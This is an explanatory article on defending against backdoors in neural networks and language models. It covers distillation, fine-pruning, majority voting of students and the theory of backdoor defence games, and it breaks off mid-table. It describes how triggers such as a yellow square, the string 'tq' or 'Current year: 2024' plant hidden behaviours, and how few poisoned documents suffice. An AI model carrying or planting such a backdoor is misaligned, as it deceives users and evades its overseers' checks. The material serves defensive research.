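# Removing backdoors by distilling, fine-tuning or pruning a suspect model

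## What does it mean to relearn a suspect model?

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights so that the outputs fit a set of examples. Someone who controls the training, or even a small part of the examples, can add a hidden second behaviour alongside the intended one. This behaviour is a backdoor if it appears on inputs with a particular feature, called the trigger, and on almost no others. Many defences start by trying to reconstruct the trigger. Others skip that step. The defender trains a new model on the suspect model's outputs, retrains the suspect model, or removes parts of it, and relies on the backdoor being lost in the process.

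In the standard image example, from *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a detector of US traffic signs to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on it. The backdoor worked on 90.3% of the altered stop signs. On ordinary signs the network scored 89.3% on average, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. When they put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Logo shapes and photographic filters that change the whole picture can also serve as triggers (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020, *Deep Learning Backdoors*).

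The trigger for a language model can be a short piece of text. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained chat models to give one fixed refusal to any request containing the rare string "tq". Their Llama models refused every time when the string was at the end of the prompt, and 0.1% of the time on the same prompts without it.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give a definition that covers both cases. Let $f$ be the original function, $f^*$ the backdoored one, $x^*$ an input with the trigger and $D$ the distribution from which inputs come. Then

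$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big]\le \varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*).$$

The disagreement rate $\varepsilon$ depends on both the model and $D$. It is tiny when stop signs with yellow squares on them are very rare in $D$, so a test on ordinary photographs will find almost no disagreement.

### The defender's position

People who want to use a suspect model usually got it from someone else. Gu and colleagues describe a user who outsources training, checks the returned model's accuracy on a private test set, and accepts the model if the score is high enough. A backdoored model passes this check. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office that buys a fraud detector with 90% accuracy. The seller has built the detector to pass a fraudulent return if the filer makes a small change to how the address is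 written, such as "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". Only the seller knows which change works on which return.

Training a model in-house doesn't rule out a backdoor either, if the data come from the open web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor at every size. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

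The defender has a model that works well but cannot trust how it was trained. They don't know whether it has a backdoor or what would trigger one. Looking for a trigger means searching the space of all possible inputs, and cryptographers proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable to anyone who cannot break standard encryption. A remedy that doesn't require detection is therefore attractive. Goldwasser and colleagues, crediting the cryptographer Or Zamir, compare such a remedy to handwashing, which doesn't require seeing the germs first and does no harm if the hands are already clean.

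The analogy makes relearning look slightly better than it is. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their guarantees for tasks whose correct answers follow a simple mathematical form, such as a nearly linear function, and those guarantees don't cover a street-sign detector. Relearning also takes computation and usually reduces accuracy. It has to be less demanding than starting over, since a defender with plenty of trustworthy labelled data and enough computing power could train a new model instead. The suspect model is worth keeping because it contains information the defender can't easily get elsewhere.

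### Distillation, step by step

Distillation is the usual way to get those things out. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed it for a different purpose, which was to squeeze a large model or a group of models into a small one that is cheaper to run. The suspect model acts as the teacher, and a second model, the student, learns to imitate it. When the student takes none of the suspect model's weights, the procedure is relearning. (For language models the student rarely starts from random weights. It is normally another pretrained model, which the defender has some reason to trust.)

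The defender first chooses a query set of inputs that the model accepts, such as photographs or prompts. These inputs need no labels. The defender then runs the suspect model on each one and stores either its final answer or its logits, the raw scores it gives every possible output before they are converted to probabilities. Finally, the defender trains the student until its outputs on the same inputs are close to the stored ones.

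To compare logits one first turns them into probabilities with a function called the softmax. If the teacher's logits are $v_1,\dots,v_N$ and the student's are $z_1,\dots,z_N$, then

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}},\qquad q_i^{(T)}=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ is 1 in normal use. A higher value flattens the distribution, so that the small probabilities of unlikely answers become large enough to influence training. A common training loss is

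$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\big(-\ln q_y^{(1)}\big)+\lambda\,T^2\sum_i p_i^{(T)}\ln\frac{p_i^{(T)}}{q_i^{(T)}}.$$

The first part is the cross-entropy, which is small when the student gives high probability to $y$, the suspect model's final answer. Hinton and colleagues used the correct label instead, but a defender may not have it. The sum in the second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The gradients of this part scale as $1/T^2$, so without the factor $T^2$, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two parts. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives distillation from answers only, and $\lambda=1$ gives distillation from logits only.

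Suppose the suspect model is a sign classifier with three classes, and its logits for a photograph of an ordinary stop sign are 4, 2 and 0. The student is untrained and gives all three classes the same score.

| | stop | speed limit | warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model's logits | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Its probabilities at $T=1$ | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Its probabilities at $T=2$ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
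| Untrained student's probabilities | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

At temperature 2 the KL divergence is

$$0.665\ln\tfrac{0.665}{0.333}+0.245\ln\tfrac{0.245}{0.333}+0.090\ln\tfrac{0.090}{0.333}\approx 0.266.$$

The cross-entropy with the answer "stop" is $-\ln(1/3)\approx 1.099$. With $\lambda=0.5$ the whole loss comes to $0.5\times1.099+0.5\times4\times0.266\approx1.08$.

The gradients are more informative than the total. Hinton and colleagues show that the slope of the soft part with respect to each student logit is $(q_i-p_i)/T$ before the factor $T^2$, which here gives −0.166, +0.044 and +0.122. A training step moves each logit in the opposite direction to its slope, so "stop" goes up and "warning" goes down almost three times as much as "speed limit". With the bare answer, the slopes are −0.667, +0.333 and +0.333, so the two wrong classes go down equally. The student therefore learns from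 the logits that this stop sign looks more like a speed-limit sign than a warning sign, which it can't learn from the answer alone.

A language model makes this kind of choice at every step of its reply, picking from many thousands of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss is an average over the steps. Sumit and colleagues, for instance, mix the two parts with a weight of 0.5 at temperature 2.

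### How much of the suspect model survives

The remedies differ in how much of the suspect model they carry over into the cleaned one, which is a convenient way to order them. Distillation into a fresh student is at one end of this range.

The least information passes from the suspect model to the student when the student trains only on the suspect model's final answers. The defender only needs to be able to query the suspect model, and the student can learn only what appears in those answers. Distillation from logits transfers more, because the student also trains on the scores the suspect model assigns to every alternative, but the defender needs access to those scores.

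Some defenders start from the suspect model's weights and deliberately damage them. Pruning deletes units or weights. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) removes units that lie dormant on clean inputs, on the theory that some of these serve the backdoor, and then trains the rest on clean data to recover lost accuracy. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) overwrites about a fifth of the weights with random values, sparing the early layers and resetting the most in the deep ones, and then distils the suspect model's logits into this partly reset copy. This is distillation but not relearning, because most of the student's weights come from the suspect model.

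Fine-tuning keeps the most of the suspect model, because the defender deletes nothing and continues to train all of its weights on data believed to be clean. For image classifiers, this data normally needs correct labels. According to Pang and colleagues, label-based defences usually need 1% to 5% of the original training set.

It is reasonable to assume by default that a remedy that carries over less from the suspect model will be safer but lose more accuracy, though the evidence for this is patchy. Pang and colleagues trained partly reset copies of the suspect model on either its final answers or its full probabilities, and averaged the results over six kinds of backdoor in image classifiers. When the query images came from the same source as the original training data, the backdoor still worked on 2.8% of triggered images with answers and 3.7% with probabilities, while accuracy was about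 a point lower with answers. With unrelated images, probabilities did slightly better at removing the backdoor, leaving it working on 15.3% of triggered images against 16.5% with answers. These gaps are small, and the students still held most of the suspect's weights, so we can't infer much about a student trained from scratch.

### Measuring whether the backdoor is gone

The percentages just quoted are attack success rates, meaning the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the hidden behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce the same behaviour, and clean accuracy is how well the model does its ordinary job. Clean accuracy is needed to interpret the other two, since a remedy that wrecks the model will also wreck the backdoor. When Sumit and colleagues distilled their 3-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students,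 accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 57% to 44% in the arm with the trigger at the end, though the students' smaller size may well account for much of that.

The false trigger rate depends a good deal on which untriggered inputs are tested. Sumit and colleagues trained Qwen models with "tq" at the end of the prompt as the trigger. The models refused 99.5% of triggered prompts and 0.3% of untouched ones, but they also refused 99% of prompts that ended in some other meaningless pair of letters. They had learned to refuse prompts with odd endings in general. Souly and colleagues run a similar check with near-triggers, which are phrases that resemble the trigger.

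A low attack success rate after the remedy shows very little by itself about whether the backdoor has gone, because the rate is not zero even for a model that never had a backdoor. The clean network of Gu and colleagues dropped from 90.0% to 82.0% accuracy when they put yellow squares on the signs. If the attack's aim is only to cause a wrong reading, that clean network has an attack success rate of 18%.

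*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) best shows why attack success rates in language models need a baseline. In one experiment, the hidden behaviour was answering harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Students of a clean teacher answered about 10% of harmful requests, and about 20% when the query set consisted of mathematics problems, evidently because the extra training weakened the students' own safety training. An attack success rate of 10% in that experiment would therefore not be evidence of a backdoor. In another experiment, the hidden behaviour was answering in French, which students of a clean teacher did about 0% of the time, so a rate of 5% would mean that a backdoor had partly survived.

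A student's result also has to be compared with its teacher's starting rate. De Muri and colleagues distilled six backdoored models from earlier work, and every student showed the backdoored behaviour on fewer than 6% of triggered requests. However, five of the six teachers had shown it on only 10% to 37%. One of them, whose trigger was the phrase "Current year: 2024", showed the behaviour on 21.0% of triggered requests, and its student on 5.7% of triggered requests and 3.7% of untriggered ones. On a test of 300 requests, that is 17 harmful replies against 11, a difference that chance could easily produce, so the result is only weak evidence for either the survival or the removal of the backdoor.

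The student should therefore be compared with one of the same kind, trained on the same query set by a teacher known to be clean. A researcher who planted the backdoor can arrange this comparison, but a defender in the field usually cannot. The defender also cannot compute an attack success rate, because that requires the trigger. The defender can measure clean accuracy, but must rely on a theoretical argument or experiments on similar models to judge whether the backdoor is gone.

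### What the student does not see

The argument for relearning is that a student cannot copy an answer that its training data never contained. Pang and colleagues point out that the suspect model's trigger-related behaviour does not appear when its inputs are clean. If the disagreement rate is small and the query set is not too large, the suspect model will probably have answered every query as a model without the backdoor would have. The student then has no example of the hidden behaviour. When it is later given a stop sign with a yellow square on it, it can only extend what it learned from ordinary signs, most of which supports the answer "stop".

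Training examples labelled by a suspect model may teach a student model more than a person would find by reading them. Hinton and colleagues distilled a classifier of handwritten digits into a smaller one and left every 3 out of the query set. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of those errors came from a single number, the student's overall bias toward answering "3", which training had set too low. After the researchers raised it, the student classified 98.6% of the threes correctly. In a harder version, the query set held only sevens and eights, and after a similar correction the student classified 86.8% of the test images correctly across all ten digits.

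The knowledge passed to the student through the small probabilities. The teacher's scores for an 8 show how much that particular 8 resembles a 3, and over thousands of examples they add up to a fair description of a 3. A backdoor may not transfer as easily, because digits share strokes with one another, whereas a trigger such as "tq" has little in common with ordinary prompts. The transfer also depended on the student seeing the probabilities, since answers alone would have given it almost no information about what a 3 is.

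Still, a backdoor that meets the definition can pass to a student trained on the suspect model's logits. For a classifier, the disagreement rate compares only final answers, and two models can give the same answer to every query while their logits differ on all of them. De Muri and colleagues built triggers out of several common words that seldom occur together. In ordinary prompts, one of these words would appear without the others, which was not enough to trigger the hidden behaviour but did shift the suspect model's logits towards it. Students trained on those logits showed the behaviour on up to about 60% of triggered inputs.

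## When does theory say the student escapes the backdoor?

The student must learn from enough of the suspect model's answers to do the ordinary task well, but not so many that it will probably see an answer produced by the backdoor. Relearning needs a wide enough range between these two limits, and learning theory lets us calculate where that range lies.

### One student

Suppose the defender draws $m$ inputs at random from $D$ and records the suspect model's answers. On each input, the backdoored function $f^*$ and the original function $f$ differ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The probability that they differ on at least one of the $m$ inputs is at most $m\varepsilon$, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and the defender makes 10,000 queries, this bound is 1%,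 so at least 99% of the time the student is trained only on answers the original function would also give.

A student trained on clean answers can still be wrong about inputs it hasn't seen. How often depends on how flexible its class of possible functions is, which is usually measured by the VC dimension, $d$. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible way of labelling those inputs 0 or 1, some function in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. For example, a class of fraud detectors might have one detector for each possible cut-off, with each detector flagging every tax return whose deductions are above its cut-off. The class can label any single return either way, but no detector can flag the return with smaller deductions and pass one with larger deductions, so $d=1$. The class of detectors that flag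 deductions between a lower and an upper limit has $d=2$.

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved in 1994 that every class has a learning method that, after $m-1$ labelled examples, errs on a fresh input with probability at most $d/m$. The method starts from $m$ inputs with one label hidden. It lists all the labellings of these inputs that functions in the class can produce, draws a line between any two that differ on exactly one input, and gives each line a direction before looking at the labels. The visible labels leave at most two candidate labellings, and if there are two, a line joins them. The method guesses the one that the line points to, so it errs only when the line points away from the true labelling.

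*When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) sketches the rest of the proof. For a class of VC dimension $d$, the lines can always be directed so that at most $d$ of them point away from any one labelling. Whichever labelling is true, then, at most $d$ of the $m$ inputs would cause an error if their label were the hidden one. All $m$ inputs are random draws, so the fresh input is equally likely to be any of them, and the chance of an error is at most $d/m$. For the cut-off detectors, for example, a learner that flags whenever it is in doubt errs only if the hidden return is the largest of those that should pass, which is one return in $m$.

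This learner's guesses on different inputs don't all have to match a single function from the class. According to *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview* (2026), this freedom lets the method overcome limits on learners that must pick one function from the class.

Putting the two risks together gives

$$\Pr[\text{student is wrong on the trigger}]\;\le\;\frac{d}{m}+m\varepsilon .$$

The first term, $d/m$, is an average over inputs and does not limit the error on an input that somebody picked, so it applies to the trigger only if the trigger is a random draw from $D$. In that case, $m$ has to be well above $d$ and well below $1/\varepsilon$ to keep both terms small. The sum is smallest at $m=\sqrt{d/\varepsilon}$, where the two terms are equal and the total is $2\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$.

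The table below is arithmetic on this bound for $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million.

| Queries $m$ | Learning error $d/m$ | Chance of meeting a disagreement $m\varepsilon$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50% | 0.2% | 50.2% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 31,600 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| 200,000 | 0.5% | 20% | 20.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 100% | no guarantee |

The bound is pessimistic about the second risk because it counts a single disagreement among the queries as a complete failure, although a student that sees one odd answer in 31,600 may well learn nothing from it. An argument by Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, suggests how many disagreements would be enough to teach the backdoor. It concerns backdoors that an attacker installs purely through the labels of poisoned examples. Training on those examples teaches the suspect model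 a rule for telling triggers from other inputs, so anyone with an equally large sample of labelled examples can rerun the training and get the same rule. Kaneko presents this as useful to a defender who wants to reconstruct the trigger, but it also means that a query set with as many triggered answers as the attacker used could teach the student the backdoor. The number of disagreements needed to teach a given student the backdoor lies somewhere between one and the number of poisoned examples the attacker used.

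### The backdoor defence game

Christiano and colleagues state the argument as a game to ask how well the best defender can do against the best attacker. All the functions in the game belong to a known class $\mathcal F$ and output 0 or 1. The moves are as follows.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses the distribution $D$ and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
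3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$, also from $\mathcal F$, that differs from $f$ on $x^*$ but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $D$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original function with a fresh random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting the original pair wins, and so does rejecting the backdoored pair. The defender also wins if the attacker's function in move 3 broke the rules.

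The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with at least that probability whatever the attacker does.

The restriction to outputs of 0 and 1 is less severe than it looks. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's companion article to its paper, suggests thinking of the game as reading a model's output one bit at a time. The defender has a complete description of the function, including its weights, and can run it on random inputs from $D$, but has no clean copy of $f$ and no independently labelled data. Someone who has bought a suspect model is in a similar position, except that the defender in the game also knows which input is under suspicion and has to judge only that one. This extra information matters because the undetectable backdoors of 2022 defeat a defender who must judge the model without being given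 a particular input.

The attacker has to commit to $f$ before seeing the trigger, and Christiano and colleagues use a small example to show why. Each function in the example is a password checker that accepts exactly one password. If the attacker could see the trigger $x^*$ first, they could choose an original checker that accepts $x^*$ and a backdoored one that accepts some other random password. Whichever pair the coin selected, the defender would see a checker that accepts one random password and an unrelated input that it almost certainly refuses. The defender could therefore only guess, even though the class has a VC dimension of 1 and the two checkers differ on just two inputs.

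The same class is easy to defend when the moves are in the proper order, with the original checker's password fixed before $x^*$ is drawn at random. The attacker can then change the answer on $x^*$ only by switching to a checker that accepts $x^*$. This gives the defender both a checker and the password it accepts, which would almost never happen by accident, so the defender rejects.

The cut-off detectors also show why the class matters. An attacker who may change at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers can move the cut-off only slightly. That changes the answer on the trigger only if the trigger lies next to the cut-off, which has a probability of about $2\varepsilon$, so for nearly every trigger the attacker cannot change the answer within the limit. A more flexible class gives the attacker more places to hide a change and also makes the student's task harder, which is why the same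 number $d$ appears on both sides of the theorem.

### Many students and a vote

Theorem 4.1 of Christiano and colleagues states that, if the defender has unlimited computing time, the highest confidence with which a class is $\varepsilon$-defendable is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ means $d\varepsilon$ up to a constant factor. The one half is there because a defender can always toss a coin. The defender's failure rate therefore shrinks in proportion to $d\varepsilon$, whereas the bound for a single student shrinks only as $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$.

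The defender gets this improvement by training $r$ students, each on a fresh set of $m-1$ queries. Every student answers the suspicious input, and the defender rejects if more than half of them contradict the suspect model. The proof sets $m$ just above $1/(5\varepsilon)$, which is far more queries than a single student could safely use.

Suppose the coin has given the defender the backdoored function and the trigger. A student can fail to give the original answer $f(x^*)$ for two reasons. It may have met a disagreement among its queries, which has a probability of at most one fifth. The students' queries are independent, so with many students the share that have met a disagreement will rarely be much above one fifth. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent events strays from its expected value, puts the probability that this share reaches a quarter at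 no more than

$$\exp\!\left(-2\left(\tfrac14-\tfrac15\right)^2 r\right)=e^{-r/200}.$$

A student trained only on clean answers may still get the triggered input wrong. The average probability of this is at most $d/m$. The students' independence doesn't help here, because they all vote on the same input, and if most students would get it wrong, adding more students adds more wrong votes. The proof therefore uses Markov's inequality, which doesn't need independence. Since the share of students who get the input wrong is at most $d/m$ on average, the probability that it reaches a quarter is at most $4d/m$.

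When neither share reaches a quarter, fewer than half of the votes are wrong, so the majority vote is $f(x^*)$. This differs from the suspect model's answer, so the defender correctly rejects. The probability of failure in this case is at most $4d/m+e^{-r/200}$.

If the coin instead gave the defender the original function, there is no backdoor, and by Markov's inequality the majority is wrong with probability at most $2d/m$. Averaging the two cases gives a failure rate of $3d/m$ plus half of $e^{-r/200}$, and the defender can make the exponential term arbitrarily small by adding students. Because $1/m$ is below $5\varepsilon$, the defender can win with probability at least $1-15d\varepsilon$.

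For the other half of the theorem, Christiano and colleagues describe an attack that no defender can beat by more than a constant factor. The attacker takes $d$ inputs that the class can shatter, gives $d-1$ of them a probability of $\varepsilon$ each, and puts all the remaining probability on the last one. The original function labels the $d-1$ rare inputs at random. When the trigger turns out to be one of them, the attacker flips its label and leaves the others alone, and shattering guarantees that the class contains a function that does this. A random label is just as random after being flipped, so the defender learns nothing by looking at it, or at any of the other labels. The defender is reduced to guessing with probability $(d-1)\varepsilon$ and so cannot win more often than $1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$. (This assumes that $(d-1)\varepsilon$ is no more than 1. Beyond that, the defender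 is guessing all the time.)

Voting helps because not every student has to be clean. With one student, $m\varepsilon$ is part of the failure rate, so the defender has to keep it small, and that stops $m$ from growing enough to make $d/m$ small too. With many students, $m\varepsilon$ only has to stay below a fixed level such as one fifth. The number of queries $m$ can then grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $\sqrt{d/\varepsilon}$, and $d/m$ falls to the order of $d\varepsilon$.

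The idea comes from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022), which considers an attacker who can replace a share $\eta$ of a learner's $n$ training examples to cause an error on one particular test input. Their learner splits the examples into about $7\eta n$ separate batches, trains on each batch and takes a majority vote. Since the attacker can alter only $\eta n$ examples, they can reach at most about a seventh of the batches. If the batches are too small, the individual learners are poor, and if they are too large, there are so few that the attacker can corrupt a majority. The resulting error is at most a constant times $\eta d$, and Hanneke and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

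In the backdoor game, the share of disagreements $\varepsilon$ takes the place of the share of replaced examples $\eta$. The main difference is that disagreements reach the students by chance, whereas a poisoner places bad examples deliberately. The poisoning proof can therefore count the bad batches, but the backdoor proof needs Hoeffding's inequality to bound their number.

When separately trained learners vote, the margin also certifies how stable the answer is against poisoning. If 70 learners split 60 to 10, an attacker would have to corrupt 25 batches to force a tie, so the answer would have been the same after any change to up to 24 examples. The certificate covers only stability, so even a large majority can be wrong.

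### A worked example

The figures in this part are calculated from the bounds in the proof. With $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, as before, a single student does best with about 31,600 queries, and its probability of failing on the trigger is then at most 6.3%.

For the vote, $m$ is about 200,000, so the term $4d/m$ is 2%. The other term, $e^{-r/200}$, depends on the number of students $r$ and falls to 0.001 with about 1,400 students ($200\ln 1{,}000\approx1{,}382$). The failure rate on the trigger is then about 2.1%. Over the whole game, the defender wins at least 98.4% of the time, and because of the matching attack, no defender can guarantee winning more than 99.95% of the time.

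The 1,400 students need about 280 million queries between them, nearly 9,000 times as many as the single student, but the failure rate falls only to a third. If the backdoored function differs from the original on the full one in a million inputs, the queries will include about 280 disagreements. The defence tolerates them because they are spread across the students. On average, about 250 students (18%) will have at least one in their training data, and the rest can outvote them. One student trained on all the queries would have all 280 disagreements in its training data, so the theorem would offer it no protection.

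The proof requires so many queries largely because the gap between one fifth and one quarter is narrow. If the defender halves the queries per student to 100,000, each student has at most a 10% chance of meeting a disagreement, and by Hoeffding's inequality, 154 students are enough to reach the same 0.001. The learning term doubles to 4%, which is still better than the single student's, and total queries drop to about 15 million.

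Voting has a better guarantee than a single student only when $d\varepsilon$ is small enough. With the constants in the proof, the main term of the bound is $20d\varepsilon$ for voting and $2\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ for one student, and the two are equal when $d\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Far below that, voting is much better. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, the bound on the single student's failure rate is 0.2%, while the main term for the vote is 0.002%.

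Now let $\varepsilon$ be one in a thousand. The number of examples a student needs and the number it can safely see are both about 1,000, which leaves no margin. The bound is 200% for a single student and larger still for the vote, so neither guarantees anything. No cleverer method could fix the worst case, because the attack on the shattered set limits any defender to a win rate of 50.05%. For $d=1{,}000$, the theorem's explicit guarantee beats a coin toss only when $\varepsilon$ is below about one in 30,000.

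Real networks have far larger VC dimensions, for which the Alignment Research Center gives the number of parameters as a rough guide. For a student with a billion parameters, the explicit guarantee would then begin at an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 30 billion, and each student would need about 6 billion queries. Kaneko calls such bounds loose at the scale of current language models. In practice, networks learn from far fewer examples than one would expect from their VC dimension, and the Alignment Research Center notes that a defence built on learning benefits from this automatically.

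A defender can measure the student's learning error. Suppose a student trained on 31,600 answers disagrees with the suspect model on 0.5% of fresh inputs. Its error against the original function must be about the same, because the suspect model and the original so rarely differ. The estimated failure rate on a random trigger is then roughly 0.5% plus the 3.2% chance that the training answers included one where the suspect model and the original differ. This estimate does not depend on $d$. It is much harder to replace $\varepsilon$ with a measurement, because that would require the original function.

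### From flagging an input to removing the backdoor

The defender in the game only flags a suspicious input, but it could remove the backdoor by returning the majority vote as the answer. When the only possible answers are 0 and 1, a flag already implies that the original function's answer is the other one. The proof bounds the probability that the vote is wrong, so the same bound applies here. In the worked example, the vote matches the original function's answer on a random trigger with probability about 98%.

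Using the students' vote is less attractive on ordinary inputs. The proof allows the vote to be wrong on up to $2d/m$ of them, or 1% in the example, while the suspect model differs from the original on only one input in a million. Flagging produces false alarms at the same rate, but a false alarm just sends a correct answer to be checked, whereas removal replaces it with a wrong one. Flagging is probably the better use of the students for a fraud detector that a person can overrule, but a system that must answer immediately may have to use the vote.

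Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish local mitigation, which returns a clean answer for one input, from global mitigation, which returns an entire clean model. Voting can provide either. The defender can train the students when a doubtful input arrives, or train them once and run all of them on every later input. The second option produces a clean replacement for the suspect model that consists of 1,400 models.

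Replacing the vote with a single function of the original kind can weaken the guarantee. Hanneke and colleagues give a version of their poisoning defence that always returns a single linear classifier. In $k$ dimensions, its error bound grows with $k^3$, whereas the bound for the plain vote grows with $k$. They don't know whether the higher power is necessary.

In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the defender has to recover the original function's answer on the input. Goldwasser and colleagues instead require the cleaned answers to be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. An answer that meets their standard can be wrong, provided the attacker had no influence on the error. This standard suits a defender who has no original function to recover because the seller never built a clean version of the model.

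### Learners that finish in reasonable time

Theorem 4.1 allows the defender unlimited time, and the method in its proof takes exponential time to find suitable directions for all the lines between labellings. Corollary 5.2 of Christiano and colleagues replaces this method with a practical learner where one exists.

The corollary is that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently learnable, in the standard probably approximately correct (PAC) model, if some algorithm can learn any function in it to any desired accuracy and reliability from examples drawn from any distribution. The running time may grow only polynomially with the length of the inputs and with the accuracy and reliability required. A class is efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method wins the game with confidence $1-\delta$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is below some threshold, which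 may shrink polynomially. The definition needs a threshold because no defense, even with unlimited time, can defeat an attacker who is allowed a large $\varepsilon$.

The proof keeps the vote and changes only the students. For a defender who wants to win 99% of the time, $\delta$ is 0.01. Each student has a probability of at least $1-\delta/12$ of learning to an error of at most $\delta/12$, so it errs on a random input with probability at most $\delta/6$, or one in 600. This bound replaces $d/m$ in the earlier calculation, and tripling it gives $\delta/2$. The number of students is the first whole number above $200\ln(1/\delta)$, which is 922, and this brings the remaining term below $\delta/2$ as well. The total failure rate is therefore below 1%.

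The number of queries per student now depends on how many examples the learning algorithm needs, and this sets the threshold for $\varepsilon$. If the algorithm needs a million examples to reach an error of one in 1,200, the backdoor may affect at most about one input in five million.

Efficient learning is enough for defence but isn't always necessary. Christiano and colleagues show that for decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender need only check how far down the tree the suspicious input travels, because a change that affects very few inputs must be at the end of a long branch. But some classes of model are so rich that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

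Neither result establishes what happens with neural networks, because there is no general proof that gradient descent, the usual way of training them, learns every function a network can represent. The Alignment Research Center treats gradient descent as a computationally efficient approximation to the ideal learner in the theorem. Experiments are needed to test whether a real student behaves like that ideal learner.

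### Sampling near the suspect model

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defence that doesn't train students at all. It picks a random function from the neighbourhood of the suspect model and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. Write $|h-f'|$ for the share of inputs from $D$ on which a function $h$ differs from the suspect function $f'$, and let $P(h)$ be a weight that the defender gives to each function beforehand. The defender draws $h$ with probability

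$$Q_{f'}(h)\;\propto\;P(h)\,e^{-m|h-f'|}.$$

This is a Boltzmann distribution, which physicists use for the probability of finding a system in a state of a given energy, with distance from the suspect model in place of energy. A larger $m$ makes the draws cluster more tightly around the suspect model. The link to relearning is that $h$ would match the suspect model on $m$ random queries with probability approximately $e^{-m|h-f'|}$, so the distribution weights each function roughly in proportion to that probability.

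Like the number of queries, $m$ must be neither too small nor too large. A small value admits functions that do the task badly, while a large one keeps the draws so close to the suspect model that they may copy the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues prove that moving the centre of the neighbourhood from the clean function $f$ to its backdoored version $f^*$ multiplies the probability of drawing any particular function by at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$. At $m=1/\varepsilon$ this factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4, so if functions drawn from around $f$ are wrong on the trigger 0.1% of the time, those drawn from around $f^*$ are wrong at most 0.74% of the time.

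With a suitable choice of $P$, the defender wins with probability $1-O\!\left(d\varepsilon\log\frac{1}{d\varepsilon}\right)$. The failure rate has an extra logarithm compared with voting, about 7 for $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, but the defender needs only one draw. The defender can also check the method's accuracy on the suspect model by measuring how often the sampled functions disagree with it on ordinary inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the corresponding error around the clean original can't be much larger, so long as $m\varepsilon$ is small.

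Sampling exactly from this distribution is infeasible for a large network. Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating it by adding random noise to the suspect model's weights, which would take far less compute than training even one student from scratch. They hope methods of this kind will work better than relearning against real backdoors, but they give no experiments. The approximation would also lose the main advantage of relearning, because nearly all of the sampled model's weights would come from the suspect.

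## Which assumptions does that guarantee need?

The voting theorem holds when the trigger is chosen at random, the class of functions has a small VC dimension, and the defender has unlimited time. In practice, the seller of a backdoored fraud detector would choose the trigger deliberately, modern networks have enormous VC dimensions, and defenders have limited time. The random trigger is the most important assumption, because without it even the simplest class of functions is impossible to defend.

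### A trigger that nobody chose

The password checkers from the backdoor game, each of which accepts exactly one password, show how complete the damage is. Suppose passwords are 20-bit strings, so there are 1,048,576 of them, all equally likely under $D$. The VC dimension $d$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is about two in a million. If the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has fixed the original function, the theorem's explicit guarantee, $1-15d\varepsilon$, is 99.997%.

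If the attacker sees the trigger $x^*$ first, they can choose an original checker that accepts $x^*$ and a backdoored one that accepts another random password, $x'$.

| Coin toss | Checker the defender receives | Input the defender receives | Checker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
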